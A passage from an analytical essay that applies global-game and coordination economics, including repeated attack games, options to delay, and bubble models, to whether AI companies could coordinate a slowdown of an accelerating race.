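For AI companies, this means that better evidence can make a new attempt possible without guaranteeing it. An outsider who saw every company's private data could tell that a slowdown had become feasible but not whether to expect one. A long period without an attempt doesn't prove that the companies think a slowdown is hopeless, since each may be waiting for a date when it expects the others to act. Refusing to try again soon after a failure doesn't show bad faith either, because when β is below 48, even a developer that badly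 wants a joint slowdown is right to refuse.

### How long the quiet lasts

Angeletos and colleagues call periods in which no attack can occur "phases of tranquility" and periods in which an attack can occur but need not "phases of distress." The names suit a central bank defending its currency. In the AI race, an attack corresponds to an attempt to slow down, so the tranquil phases are bad for someone who hopes the race will slow.

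Their second corollary states that the largest attempt possible at a given date, if it fails, always starts a quiet phase, which lasts longer the more slowly private evidence arrives. Solving equation (5) for a few histories of the example shows how much the lengths vary:

| Latest failed attempt | New floor | β at which another becomes possible |
|---|---|---|
| First date, β = 1 | 0.22 | about 48 |
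| Larger attempt at β = 50 | 0.43 | about 1,350 |
| Smaller attempt at β = 100 | 0.30 | about 117 |
| Larger attempt at β = 100 | 0.48 | about 18,000 |

An attempt that comes slightly too early can therefore prevent another one for a long time. If θ is 0.45, a large attempt at β = 50 brings in 37 percent of developers and fails, and nobody can try again until β reaches about 1,350. If the developers had waited until β = 100, a large attempt would have brought in 58 percent and succeeded.

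A fall in c can end a quiet phase sooner. If c falls from 0.5 to 0.4 after the first failure, a second attempt becomes possible at a β of about 17 instead of 48. Evidence of AI acceleration could change c, which equals k/(b + k), by changing the benefit b of a successful slowdown or the loss k from a failed one. If b rises by half and k stays the same, c falls from 0.5 to 0.4. If k rises faster than b, c rises and the quiet phase gets longer.

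A defender of the status quo can make an attack costlier. Angeletos and colleagues suggest that a central bank could hold off speculators by raising interest rates. But speculators keep learning, so the bank may need ever higher rates and may only postpone the crisis. By inference, a government that wants the race to continue could make slowing costlier for companies, by threatening their contracts for example, but might have to keep raising that cost.

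### Why pessimists get more chances

Whether further attempts are ever possible depends on the prior mean z, which is how many developers everyone initially thinks a slowdown needs. Theorem 1 of the paper gives the conditions. When c is at most one half, there is a single dividing value of z:

- At or below it, the equilibrium is unique, and the only attempt comes at the first date.
- Above it, there are infinitely many equilibria. For any date and any number N, some equilibrium has N attempts after that date.

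In the running example, z is 1, above the dividing value of 0.5, so attempts can recur forever. If z were 0, the first threshold would be 0.78 and better private evidence would only lower the one-shot threshold, so no attempt could follow a failure. Developers who start out optimistic make one big attempt and can't try again if it fails. When developers start out pessimistic, their first attempt is small, so its failure rules out little, and better evidence gradually outweighs their initial pessimism.

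When c is above one half, there are intermediate cases. With c = 0.7, α = 1 and β₁ = 1, the equilibrium is still unique if the prior mean is at or below about −0.02. Between about −0.02 and 0.08, a few more attempts may occur, but they stop by some fixed date. Between 0.08 and 0.3, a second attempt always becomes possible eventually, though its failure may rule out a third. Above 0.3, any number of attempts can occur.

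The game can have multiple equilibria even with a finite horizon, though it has infinitely many only if the horizon is infinite. With just two dates, the example has several equilibria if β is above about 48 at the second date. A deadline that ends the game before β reaches that level, such as a point of no return, restores a unique equilibrium by ruling out a second attempt.

### News that everybody sees

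So far, developers have had no new evidence in common. When Angeletos and colleagues add a public signal of θ at every date, multiplicity no longer depends on the prior mean. They prove in Theorem 2 that several equilibria then always exist, whatever the precision of the private and public signals and however few dates follow the first. Sufficiently encouraging public news always makes a new attempt possible, and the floor keeps doing nothing possible too.

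A second attempt may require very encouraging news. In the running example, suppose that after the first failure developers get no new private evidence but see one public signal as precise as their prior. A second attempt becomes possible only if the signal is about −0.77 or lower, which happens about 13 percent of the time if θ is 0.35. Each failed attempt also means that the next news must be more encouraging to make another attempt possible. Quiet phases therefore still follow failures, but chance now affects when they end.

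Developers learn from the race itself as well as from published evidence, so whoever publishes that evidence does not fully control what they believe. *Informational Puts* (2024), a paper on how an information designer can steer players who are trying to coordinate, makes the same point about regime-change games in general, where players learn from the regime's survival whatever the designer discloses.

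### If there are only a few developers

Angeletos and colleagues acknowledge that their results do not cover large players or irreversible actions. The leading AI companies are few and large, and they watch each other closely, so some of the results apply to them better than others.

In an online supplement, Angeletos and colleagues let players see the size of the previous attempt with some error. A failed attempt then provides evidence as well as bad news, and a new attempt can become possible immediately, an effect they call snowballing. In the running example, this requires β to jump from 1 to about 48 at once, which happens if each developer privately observes the 18 percent share with a typical error of about four percentage points. Companies can probably count which of their rivals have announced a slowdown, although a rival may announce one without slowing down. Long quiet phases are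 therefore less certain among AI labs than in the baseline.

If everyone saw the share exactly, and knew that the others had, they could infer θ from it, because only a θ of 0.35 gives a share of 18 percent at the first date. The critical mass would become common knowledge. Either a slowdown or a race could then follow for any θ up to 1, so the ceiling of 0.5 on successful attempts would disappear.

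With four equal labs, though, the labs can infer much less from the number that slow, because four private errors do not average out. One lab may slow because θ is low or because its own signal was misleading. If one lab slows and the race continues, the others learn for certain only that θ is above 0.25. That still removes any reason to slow alone, so expecting no further attempts becomes self-fulfilling again. Multiple equilibria should therefore still return, even though a failed attempt no longer puts the baseline's neat floor under θ.

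A large lab's own participation also makes an attempt more likely to succeed. Suppose private signals are very precise and a lab at the cutoff has no idea how its signal ranks among the four. It then considers it equally likely that zero, one, two or three of the others will slow. If a slowdown needs two labs, including itself, it gives the attempt a 75 percent chance. If a slowdown needs three, the chance is 50 percent, which is just enough to justify slowing when c is 0.5. In the baseline, where each player is too small to affect the outcome, the same c only allows slowdowns that need at most half of the developers, so the 0.5 ceiling is too low for a small group.

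The assumption that players are short-sighted is harder to apply to AI labs. *Informational Puts* notes that no single player in a standard regime-change game can influence when the regime fails, so a player loses nothing by ignoring the future. A lab that makes up a quarter of the race can influence the timing. It might stay out of an early slowdown attempt because a failure would make the next one harder, or it might slow down to show the other labs what it believes.

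In *Repeated Coordination with Private Learning* (Basu, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2018), two players do look ahead. Each decides at every date whether to invest, which yields a gain only if an unknown state is good and the other invests too. They see each other's choices and keep receiving private signals about the state, but cannot talk. In the equilibrium the paper constructs, both players first wait long enough to gather strong evidence, and each then invests if it is confident enough. They continue until at least one of them doesn't invest. Both then stop for a cooling-off period whose length is set in advance, gather more evidence and try again.

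If the state is good, the players eventually invest together permanently with probability one, and if it is bad, they eventually stop trying. This holds however impatient they are, and very patient players do almost as well as players who knew the state from the start. So a failed joint attempt need not be a disaster for two watchful rivals. They still pause afterward, but as part of a plan, whereas the developers in the baseline have no choice but to pause, given their beliefs.

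There are multiple equilibria here too, for a simpler reason. Investing alone is never worthwhile in either state, so there is always an equilibrium in which neither player ever invests. The comparison with AI labs is limited because the model makes coordination harder in one way and easier in another. Labs can talk to each other, but Basu and colleagues rule out communication because it would make their question trivial. Their players can also wait indefinitely without the state getting worse, which makes coordination easier.

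Not every dynamic model brings back multiple equilibria. In *Inertial Coordination Games* (Koh, Li and Uzui, 2024), a player's gain from a risky action depends on how many others took it at the previous date. This might describe AI slowdowns that build on one another, if each lab that slows leaves behind monitoring tools or a precedent that makes it easier for the next lab to slow. The players never observe past choices or payoffs, so they learn nothing directly from a failed attempt. Given how many players took the action at the start, the model has a unique prediction.

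That prediction depends on how quickly private evidence accumulates. If its total precision grows more slowly than the square of time, everyone eventually takes the risk-dominant action, which is the best choice for a player who knows the facts and expects half of the others to take it. Early attempts then make no difference in the long run. This is true of signals of constant quality, whose total precision grows in proportion to time. If precision grows faster than the square of time, for example because players keep meeting at random and sharing everything they know, an early attempt can become self-fulfilling.

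Koh and colleagues also show that when signals are precise, nearly everyone may stick to one action for a long time and then switch at almost the same time. A sudden slowdown after years of racing would therefore not prove that the labs had jumped from one equilibrium to another.

### What holds in every equilibrium

Multiplicity leaves a good deal that one can predict. In the running example without public news, the possible values of θ divide as follows:

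| Critical mass θ | Outcome | Probability under the prior |
|---|---|---|
| 0.22 or less | The race slows at the first date in every equilibrium | 22% |
| Between 0.22 and 0.5 | The race slows in some equilibria and never in others | 9% |
| From 0.5 to 1 | The race never slows, though it would if everyone slowed | 19% |
| Above 1 | No slowdown by these developers can work | 50% |

In the first corollary of Angeletos and colleagues, every attempt fails if θ is above 0.5, but the timing and number of attempts are uncertain. After some date, an attempt is always possible but never inevitable, and any number can occur. If θ is 0.35, the outcome is uncertain too.

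The table also shows that the multiplicity is limited. If θ were common knowledge, both outcomes would be possible for every value above 0 and up to 1, a range with a prior probability of 34 percent. Private uncertainty and learning from failure reduce that probability to 9 percent. Most of the difference consists of races that the developers could have slowed together but never will.

*Selection-Free Predictions in Global Games with Endogenous Information and Multiple Equilibria* (Angeletos and Pavan, 2012) developed a way to find such predictions in a related game. A policy maker who knows how strong a regime is can first take a costly step to defend it. Each of the other players sees that step and a private signal of the regime's strength, then decides whether to attack. The game has many equilibria because players can read different levels of defence as the sign of a strong regime.

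The paper rules out behaviour that cannot occur in any equilibrium, instead of choosing among the equilibria. A policy maker with a very strong regime never defends it. People whose signals suggest a very strong regime therefore do not attack when they see no defence, so slightly weaker regimes need no defence either. The same argument then applies to still weaker regimes, down to a limit. Similar reasoning works upwards from regimes so weak that they collapse whatever anyone does. The paper then treats the choice of equilibrium as random and examines what an observer could predict without knowing which equilibrium was chosen.

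Under mild conditions on the policy maker's payoffs, a weaker regime is at least as likely to fall as a stronger one. Policy makers defend only regimes of intermediate strength, and they do so less often as private signals become more precise. None of these predictions holds when everyone knows the regime's strength. If a government knew θ and defended the AI race in this way, its intervention would itself discourage developers from slowing, because in equilibrium policy makers defend only a regime that will survive.

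Angeletos and Pavan leave learning over time to future work, but one of their predictions carries over to repeated attempts. In every equilibrium of the baseline model of Angeletos and colleagues, there is a threshold at each date, and the race has slowed by then if θ is below it and has not if θ is above it. So the probability that the race has slowed by a given date never rises with θ, however chance picks among those equilibria. In the example, by the time β reaches 100, the race has certainly slowed if θ is below 0.217 and certainly has not if θ is above 0.48. Between those values, the theory allows any probability from 0 to 1.

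Multiple equilibria make such a model harder to estimate from data. Baker and colleagues could estimate the one-shot game from the history of coups because its unique equilibrium links the model's parameters to outcomes. When attempts can be repeated, the same parameters are compatible with different histories, so a year in which no lab tried to slow down could reflect discouraging evidence or a shared expectation that nobody would try. Angeletos and Pavan propose treating the choice of equilibrium as one source of randomness in the data, which lets researchers test the predictions that hold in every equilibrium.

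## When waiting for better information helps and when it comes too late

A developer that doubts whether the others will slow can also carry on for now, watch what happens, and slow later if the prospects look good. Several economists have found that the option to wait can make coordination more likely, even though all the players could keep waiting for one another and never act. The result depends on what players learn while they wait and how much they lose by waiting. These models are mostly about investors, so applying them to AI developers is again an inference.

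### How a second chance can help

Dasgupta (2007), in *Coordination and delay in global games*, changes the one-shot game by letting players put off an irreversible action until they know more. An earlier version, *Coordination, Learning, and Delay* (Dasgupta, 2001), works out the formulas. Translated to a slowdown, each developer can slow at a first date, slow at a second date, or never slow. The attempt works if everyone who slowed at either date adds up to the critical mass θ. The payoffs are:

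| | The attempt works | The attempt fails |
|---|---|---|
| Slow at the first date | 1 − c | −c |
| Slow at the second date | 1 − c − d | −c |
| Never slow | 0 | 0 |

The new number, d, is the cost of delay. Before the second date, developers that waited see roughly how many others have slowed.

Suppose all signals are very precise, so a developer that waits will almost always know whether joining is worthwhile. If a developer now puts probability P on success, waiting is worth about P(1 − c − d) and slowing at once is worth P − c. The two are equal when P = c/(c + d). Developers with a higher P slow at once, and the others wait.

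With c = 0.5 and d = 0.25, developers must be at least two thirds confident of success to slow at once, compared with one half in the one-shot game. Fewer of them therefore slow at the first date. Those that wait can still join later, and they do if their new information leads them to believe the chance of success is at least c/(1 − d), which is also two thirds here. At the highest critical mass the developers can reach, a third of them slow at once and a third of the rest slow later, for a total of 5/9, or about 0.56, compared with a limit of 0.5 in the one-shot game.

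In general, the highest critical mass at which the attempt works is

1 − c²/((c + d)(1 − d))

This is above the one-shot limit of 1 − c exactly when d is between 0 and 1 − c. The lower bound is the condition in Dasgupta's published result that, as noise vanishes, the option to delay reduces coordination failure as long as acting early yields more than acting late. The upper bound only requires that joining a successful slowdown late is still worth something. The improvement is largest halfway between the bounds. When d is near 0, waiting loses very little, so nearly everyone waits and plays the one-shot game at the second date. When d is near 1 − c, joining late gains almost nothing, so nobody who waits ever slows, and the one-shot game takes place at the first date.

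Economists call the reluctance to go first the penguin effect, after penguins that hang back from the water in case there are predators in it. Hanging back does no harm in this model because confident players go first anyway and give doubtful ones a reason to follow. Dasgupta suggests that a government financing a risky project could sell its debt in two rounds and publish the first round's take-up. Organisers of a joint slowdown could do the same, but they should let developers choose their round. If they assigned half the developers to each round, the highest workable critical mass in the example would fall to 0.42, below the one-shot limit, because a doubtful developer in the first round would get no second chance.

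### What developers learn while they wait

In Dasgupta's model, players who wait learn just as much from a few early movers as from many. *Individual delay, Learning, and Aggregate Coordination with strategic complementarities* (Chamley and Zhou, 2022) drops this assumption. Its players see only whether early participation has passed some level. When players lose little by waiting, they coordinate less than in the one-shot game, especially if they can see only whether the status quo has already fallen.

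An earlier draft, *Delay and Learning in Coordination* (Chamley and Zhou, 2022), explains why. Players who join after good news may join an attempt that has already succeeded, in which case they contribute nothing. The early movers have to succeed by themselves, and there are fewer of them than there would be if nobody could wait.

Dasgupta's payoffs show how much this matters. If developers that wait learn only whether the race has slowed, a share d/(c + d) slows at once at the critical point, and no one else helps. The table gives the highest critical mass at which a slowdown works when c is 0.5 and signals are very precise. The last column is calculated from Dasgupta's payoffs and is not a published result.

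| Cost of delay d | No option to wait | Those who wait learn θ almost exactly | Those who wait learn only whether the race has slowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.50 | 0.52 | 0.09 |
| 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.56 | 0.33 |
| 0.45 | 0.50 | 0.52 | 0.47 |

The possible loss is much larger than the possible gain, at least for this value of c. AI developers are somewhere between the last two columns, because they see their rivals' announcements more clearly than their rivals' actual pace.

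Very precise signals are also a generous assumption. Park, Touri and Vasconcelos (2026), in *Strategic Delay and Coordination Efficiency in Global Games*, allow for noisier ones. In their version with infinitely many players, the share that acts early reveals θ, so there are again two equilibria, and the researchers assume that the players then choose the better one. Even so, they prove that the option to delay raises total welfare only under certain sufficient conditions: either delay reduces payoffs enough, whatever the noise, or the noise is small enough, whatever the loss from delay. The option can lower welfare when signals are poor and delay reduces payoffs only slightly, because too many players put off acting. AI developers seem uncomfortably close to these conditions, since they have poor evidence about one another's willingness to slow and may see little harm in waiting another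 quarter.

Papers disagree about whether delay is harmful when it reduces payoffs only slightly. *Strategic Delay in Global Games* (Larson, 2016) shows that when delay doesn't reduce payoffs too much, players coordinate efficiently whenever the investment is "worth waiting for". The discussion paper *The effect of options on coordination* finds that coordination improves when players can wait longer for others to act, but worsens when they can postpone their own actions. Very patient players can end up with almost nothing even when the gains from coordination would be enormous. *Learning and Strategic Delay in a Dynamic Coordination Game* (Qi, 2022) finds that a delay option without learning leaves the outcome the same as in the one-shot game, so in that model all of the improvement from delay comes from learning.

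These results depend on different payoffs and assumptions about what players observe, so they do not support a general conclusion about waiting when players lose little by it. They do suggest asking anyone who proposes to wait what they expect to learn by a given date.

### Many rounds of private learning

The most optimistic result comes from *Efficient Dynamic Coordination with Individual Learning* (Dasgupta, Steiner and Stewart, 2007). In its model, two players have many rounds in which to make an irreversible investment. Each gets a new private signal every round and does not see what the other has done. The project succeeds if conditions are good enough and both have invested by the last round, even if in different rounds. Investing later brings smaller gains if the project succeeds and smaller losses if it fails.

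Suppose a player would gain as much from success as it would lose from failure, and both amounts shrink by 10 percent each round. The player never invests if it thinks success is less than 50 percent likely, and it invests at once if it thinks success is more than 95 percent likely. Between those two levels, its choice depends on what it expects to learn.

With enough rounds, both players almost certainly invest whenever joint investment can work. If they had to invest in the same round and investing required a confidence above one half, they would usually fail however precise their signals became, unless the state were so good that the project would succeed without them.

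The difference comes from what each player needs to believe about the other. A player's confidence goes up and down as signals arrive. Over a long enough game, it will almost certainly exceed any given level short of certainty at least once, provided that the state is as good as the player needs it to be. Because investment is permanent, each player only needs to believe that its partner will have been confident at some point before the end, not necessarily now. The proof starts with states so good that investing is safe whatever the partner does, then extends the argument step by step to slightly worse states until it covers every state in which joint investment can work.

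For two AI developers, this would mean they could slow down months apart, each without knowing whether the other had, and still succeed. But the first to slow down would have to stay slow until the other joined. Anthropic's delay of at least six weeks would not be enough if its rival needed a year to become convinced. There must also be time for many signals. Players in the model know when the last round is, and under the theorem, that round can be as far away as necessary.

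### Whether early moves should be reversible

A developer would be more willing to slow down early if it could reverse that decision later. The option to reverse can only help a single decision-maker, but *Reversibility in Dynamic Coordination Problems* (Kováč and Steiner, 2008) shows that it can hurt when every player has it, because each then has to worry that the others will change their minds.

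Their project has an early and a late stage. They compare a game in which players choose once, at the start, with two alternatives: one in which players can join early and leave before the late stage, and one in which players can hold back and join for the late stage only. Players learn privately between the stages. The effect of each option depends on how the stages are linked:

| Link between the stages | Option to leave | Option to join late |
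|---|---|---|
| Early participation pays more if many take part later | More coordination failures | Fewer coordination failures |
| Late participation pays more if many took part early | Fewer coordination failures | More coordination failures |
| No link | No effect | No effect |

If people can leave, late participation is never higher than early participation. That hurts when the early stage needs a large late turnout and helps when the late stage benefits from a large early one. If people can join late, participation grows over time and the effects reverse.

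A slowdown could have either link. Suppose developers slow down to make time for a two-year safety project, and the first year's work is wasted if they go back to racing before the project is finished. Then making it easy to leave makes the slowdown less likely to work, and letting hesitant developers join late makes it more likely to. Suppose instead that the first developers to slow down build tools for checking one another's pace, and everyone relies on these tools later. Then a trial period with a right to leave is a good idea, but letting developers join late encourages them to wait for others to build the tools. Real slowdowns probably have both links, and the net effect would depend on which is stronger.

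### A window that may close

In all of these models, delay lowers the payoff but does not destroy the opportunity. Dasgupta's late movers earn d less, but their project is as likely to succeed as if they had joined on the first day. In the game with many rounds, both players can wait until the last round. Assuming that the opportunity lasts is reasonable for a new technology standard or a factory. It may be wrong for AI that speeds up its own development, where there may be a point after which slowing no longer prevents the harm.

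If one developer's delay keeps the race going past a point of no return, every other developer suffers too, including those that were ready to slow. Because d falls only on the player who delays, it doesn't fully capture even a small chance of passing that point.

The numbers in the following example are invented for illustration and don't come from a published model. Two developers expect a signal that will reveal whether the acceleration is dangerous, and they can slow down now or wait for it.

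- The acceleration is dangerous with probability p.
- If it is dangerous, the window for slowing closes before the signal arrives with probability q.
- If the window closes, each developer loses L.
- Slowing from now until the signal arrives costs each of them c. If the news is good, they can speed up again.

Here c is the loss from slowing, measured in the same units as L, and is no longer a fraction between 0 and 1. If both slow, each loses c but avoids an expected loss of pqL, so slowing together is better than waiting if pqL is greater than c. With p = 0.2, q = 0.1, L = 100 and c = 1, the expected loss avoided is 2, so both would prefer to slow together.

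Now suppose that the slowdown works only if both take part, and that a developer that slows alone also loses k to its rival. If it thinks the rival will join with probability r, slowing gains it r·pqL on average and costs it c + (1 − r)k. It slows only if

r > (c + k)/(pqL + k)

With k = 1, each side needs to be at least two thirds sure that its rival will join. If each thinks the other has a 50% chance of joining, both wait, although both would be better off slowing down together.

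| Probability q that the window closes before the signal, if there is danger | Expected loss from waiting, pqL | Required confidence that the rival will join |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.10 | 2 | 2/3 |
| 0.15 | 3 | 1/2 |
| 0.25 | 5 | 1/3 |

So there is a range, for q between 0.05 and 0.15, in which a joint slowdown is worthwhile but even odds are not enough to start one. Once q reaches 0.25, a developer needs to be only one third sure of its rival, and at even odds both slow. Greater danger has solved the coordination problem. But if the developers waited through an earlier interval in which q was 0.1, they had already run a 2 percent chance of disaster, which is p times q. (A window that is still open is also weak evidence of safety. Taking that into account lowers p to about 0.18 and raises the required confidence from 0.33 to 0.36, which doesn't change the point.)

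The developers could become just as willing to slow down without running more risk. At q = 0.1, removing the penalty k for slowing alone reduces the required confidence from two thirds to one half, just as raising q to 0.15 does. Evidence that raised p from 0.2 to 0.3 would also reduce it to one half, if it arrived in time.

How long the developers must wait for a signal matters as much as how fast the danger approaches. Outsiders waited 16 weeks for METR's assessment of Anthropic's July models. At the doubled pace, developers make as much progress in that time as they used to make in 32 weeks. The probability q applies to a wait like this, so publishing the same evidence sooner would reduce q.

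A closing window also limits the optimistic result about many rounds. If there is danger, the developers can expect about nine signals before the window closes when q is 0.1 in each interval, and three when q is 0.25. The theorem guarantees success only when the number of rounds is large enough, and three or nine may not be enough.

### Which choice keeps the options open

The theory of investment under uncertainty offers a familiar argument for waiting. Suppose a firm can build a plant now or next year, and can't recover the money if the market turns out to be poor. Even if the plant is likely to be profitable, the firm may do better to wait, because by next year it may know enough to avoid building in a poor market. Economists call the value of keeping this choice open option value. Work by McDonald and Siegel in the 1980s and by Dixit and Pindyck in the 1990s made the idea standard, though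 Kováč and Steiner point out that it concerns a single decision-maker facing outside shocks, not players who are uncertain about one another.

If an AI developer can slow for a few months and then resume its old pace with only moderate losses, slowing keeps more options open than racing until the evidence is better. The argument can seem to favour racing because a company that slows may permanently lose staff, customers and its lead, but passing a point of no return is also irreversible, and it affects everyone. In the calculation above, the signal arrives whether or not the developers slow, so they save c by waiting to slow but learn nothing extra.

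This last step may fail in practice. Some evidence about how much AI speeds up research exists only because companies use their best models for research. A slowdown that stopped this use would make the next signal less informative, and c would have to include that loss. Less information would be lost if the slowdown limited the training of larger models but let companies keep studying their existing ones.

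Competition also reduces the option value of waiting. In *Can Greater Uncertainty Hasten Investment?*, Mason and Weeds (2003) find that when investment is irreversible and there is an advantage to being first, the fear that a rival will move first reduces this value and may eliminate it. When firms also benefit or suffer from one another's investment, that fear and these effects together can even make them invest sooner. An AI developer that would choose to study its current models for another year if it had no rivals may therefore feel forced to invest in the next generation without waiting.

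*Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) models this conflict as a race between two states to deploy a risky technology. Waiting has the opposite meaning here, because a state that waits is delaying its use of the technology, which resembles slowing. It waits to learn how to use the technology safely.

Each state has a level of knowledge from 1 to 3, which rises by chance over time. In each period it can deploy the most powerful version it can build, deploy a weaker version it understands better, or wait. A more powerful version improves a state's chance of winning, but it also raises the risk of a disaster that would hurt the two states alike. A state that reaches level 3 can deploy without risk. In the paper's numerical examples, each state below that level has a 25 percent chance per period of moving up, so a state with no rival would usually benefit from waiting, and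 fairly soon.

Whether the states wait depends on how dangerous they think deployment is and how much they dislike losing. In an example with fairly low enmity, where losing is 30 percent as bad as a disaster, one state starts ahead of the other. If deploying the most powerful available version has less than about a 17 percent chance of causing a disaster, both always deploy it. Between about 17 and 20 percent, the state that is behind can hold back. Above 20 percent, the leader can also hold back until its rival catches up. As the risk from deployment rises past each of these thresholds, the overall chance of disaster falls because the states become more careful.

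These figures are for the safest equilibrium in each case. Stafford and colleagues find that in some middle-range cases, each state will hold back only if it expects the other to. So learning by holding back has the same coordination problem as slowing down. Waiting to learn is also risky. While one state waits, the other may overtake it, deploy first and win, or cause a disaster that learning can no longer prevent.

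### The price of a false alarm

The best reason to wait is that developers who slow on weak evidence will often be wrong. At p = 0.2, four out of five slowdowns respond to a danger that isn't there. The calculation already includes the direct cost c of each slowdown, but a false alarm also makes the next appeal less convincing. An attempt that too few developers joined discourages later attempts for a different reason, which is that it shows the critical mass is high.

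Suppose that after one unnecessary slowdown the developers take the next warning half as seriously, so that p is 0.1 instead of 0.2. At q = 0.25, the confidence they need in each other rises from one third to 0.57, so even odds, which would have been more than enough before, are now too low. If the second warning is correct, the first slowdown may have prevented one that was needed.

This cost can be included in the decision. Let F be the expected harm from lost credibility if the alarm proves false. Slowing together now is worthwhile if

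pqL > c + (1 − p)F

With the original numbers and q = 0.1, the developers should slow down now only if F, the harm a false alarm does to later efforts, is less than 1.25 times the harm of the slowdown itself. Otherwise they should wait, even if each is certain that the other would join. At q = 0.25 the limit is 5. A supporter of waiting can therefore accept the whole argument about the point of no return and still be right, provided that credibility is valuable and the window is unlikely to close soon. Nobody has measured F for AI, and it may be hard to measure, because a slowdown that prevented a disaster can look afterwards like one that was never needed.

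Stafford and colleagues describe a false alarm from the summer of 1942. At secret meetings in Berkeley, the physicist Edward Teller suggested that a nuclear explosion might ignite the nitrogen in the atmosphere or the hydrogen in the oceans. His calculations were flawed, but the physicists kept worrying until they tested the first bomb in 1945. If the United States had abandoned the project in 1942 because of Teller's first estimate, it would have given up the bomb because of an error, while it feared that Germany was building one.

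The physicists could safely wait for better calculations because nothing could ignite until they set off a bomb. In the terms used above, q was zero for three years, and they knew it would stay zero until the day of the test. AI developers do not know which training run, if any, would be the equivalent of that test.

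## What happens when developers learn at different times and the danger grows

In the models so far, all developers make their decisions on the same dates, and the critical mass and the danger stay fixed. In 2026, AI companies became convinced of the acceleration at different times, and the danger was probably growing while they decided. Both differences affect when a slowdown could start.

### A bubble that outlives its discovery

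The best-known model of people learning something one after another is about stock markets. *Bubbles and Crashes* (Abreu and Brunnermeier, 2003) explains how an overpriced market can keep rising long after the professional traders who know it is overpriced could together bring it down.

The share price grows at a rate g, higher than the safe interest rate r. Fundamental value justifies this growth until a random date t₀, which arrives with probability λ per month. After t₀, a growing fraction S of the price is a bubble. Traders notice the overpricing at an even rate over the next η months. Each trader knows when they noticed, but not whether they were among the first or the last.

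The market crashes once a share κ of the traders has sold. If that never happens, it crashes at an outside deadline, when the bubble reaches a maximum age. The crash wipes out a fraction S of the price. Traders who sold earlier avoid this loss, but at most a share κ of all traders can do so.

A trader who stays in the market for another month gains g − r and risks losing S. If h is the hazard rate of a crash, the trader should sell once hS exceeds g − r. To find h, write T = κη for the time it takes until enough traders know, and suppose that everyone sells w months after noticing. The market then crashes T + w months after t₀. A trader who reaches its own selling date and sees the market still standing can infer that the bubble began at most T months before it noticed. Its hazard rate at that moment is

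h = λ/(1 − e^(−λT))

This doesn't depend on w, but S grows with the age of the bubble. So traders wait until S reaches (g − r)/h. If the bubble can get that big before the deadline, their selling makes it collapse. If it can't, too few traders sell in time and the bubble lasts until the deadline.

The table shows two invented cases. In both, κ is one half, λ is 1 percent a month, g − r is 6 percent a month, the deadline is 48 months, and the fundamental value grows at r after t₀. Months are counted from t₀.

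| | Traders notice over 20 months | Traders notice over 40 months |
|---|---|---|
| Enough traders know | Month 10 | Month 20 |
| All traders know | Month 20 | Month 40 |
| Each trader's wait after noticing | About 4 months | About 31 months |
| Crash | Month 14, from within | Month 48, at the deadline |
| Fraction of the price lost | 57% | 94% |

In the second case the bubble survives for eight months after every trader knows about it, and only 43 percent have sold by the deadline. It lasts because traders are uncertain about one another's timing. They had no better equilibrium to settle on, since the equilibrium is unique in each case (given a mild restriction on beliefs). Brunnermeier notes in lecture slides on the model that without sequential awareness the bubble would burst immediately, because each trader would try to sell before the rest.

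Knowledge about other people's knowledge spreads even more slowly. In the first case, half the traders know of the bubble at month 10, but it would take until month 20 for half of them to know that half of them know. Each further level of knowledge about others' knowledge takes another ten months.

### What carries over to a slowdown

A trader does best by selling just before everybody else, but a developer that slows just before everybody else loses ground in the meantime. Most of the analogy therefore fails, because the fear of selling too late ends the bubble when it collapses from within. If a small developer could join a slowdown at the moment it took hold and benefit just as much, it would wait for that moment, as would the others, and nobody would begin. Dasgupta's developers avoid this only because they gain more by joining early than by joining late. By inference, the delay among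 AI developers could be longer than among traders, and it need not end.

Abreu and Brunnermeier point out that the usual global-game methods fail in their model, partly because traders compete to get out and partly because they learn from the bubble's survival. If traders are known to sell as soon as they notice the bubble, one that hasn't burst must be young, which gives a trader reason to stay in the market. Developers could make a similar inference. If everyone expects companies to slow soon after they see the danger, a race that continues at full speed suggests that few have seen it.

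Abreu and Brunnermeier contrast their model with a 1995 model by Stephen Morris, in which players have unsynchronised clocks and get no reward for moving first. In that respect, Morris's model is closer to a slowdown than theirs, and global-game methods do apply to it. But its players can act only on their own clocks, not on the calendar or on what they have gained or lost so far. AI developers can see the date and that the race is still on.

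The uncertainty about who knows does carry over directly. A company convinced by its internal data in July 2026 could not tell whether it was the first or last of the leading labs to be convinced. Suppose that a slowdown needs three of four labs, and that they become convinced two months apart. Enough labs are convinced four months after the first, but the third has no way of knowing that it is the third. When OpenAI and Anthropic published their loss curves in November and December, each gave the other labs some idea of when its own pace had changed. Such disclosures could shorten the delay even if they revealed nothing new about the danger.

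With only two players, the details of timing may matter a lot. *Common Knowledge, Regained* (2023) models a coordinated attack in which two players may enter at different dates, learn at different dates whether an attack can succeed, and send messages that arrive after random delays. Its examples have equilibria with quite different structures, depending on what the players believe about those dates and delays.

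### News that moves everyone at once

Abreu and Brunnermeier also add public events that occur at random and carry no information about the value of the shares. Only traders who have known of the bubble for some time pay attention to these events. In one equilibrium, all of these traders sell whenever such an event occurs. If there are enough of them, the bubble bursts early, so news can have a much larger effect than its content would justify.

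If too few traders sell, the bubble survives for a while. In the first case in the table, suppose traders respond to events once they have known about the bubble for two months. After an event in month 8, 30 percent of them sell, which is not enough to burst it. Everybody can now infer that the bubble is less than 12 months old, since an older one would have burst. Even traders who had sold before the event buy back in, and selling resumes only when those who had noticed the bubble too recently to join the failed attempt reach their own selling date.

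This resembles the quiet phase after a failed attack in the repeated game, where players learn from the failure that the critical mass is high. Here, they learn instead that too few people had noticed yet, which time alone will fix. After a failed attempt to slow AI development, it would matter which of these explanations the labs believed.

In another equilibrium, traders ignore every event. Abreu and Brunnermeier remark that there are so many possible signals that traders must also coordinate on which ones to respond to. Traders watched trade figures in the 1980s and Alan Greenspan's statements in the late 1990s. For AI developers, the possible signals in autumn 2026 included Amodei's essay, METR's assessment and OpenAI's loss record, and it was not obvious which, if any, everyone would treat as the cue. Dates that everyone knows in advance make no difference in the bubble model, since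 traders would try to sell before them. Developers have no such reason to move early, so a summit with a fixed date might still help them act together.

News may not need to be dramatic to change what developers do. According to *Informational Puts*, when players can change course only now and then, public information can shift them from one pattern of play to another without a large shock.

### A critical mass that moves

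Angeletos and colleagues extend their repeated game by letting the critical mass change. To succeed at date t, an attempt needs a share of developers of at least θ + δω_t, where ω_t is a random shock and δ sets its size. A fall in the critical mass might represent a government starting to restrain companies outside the group.

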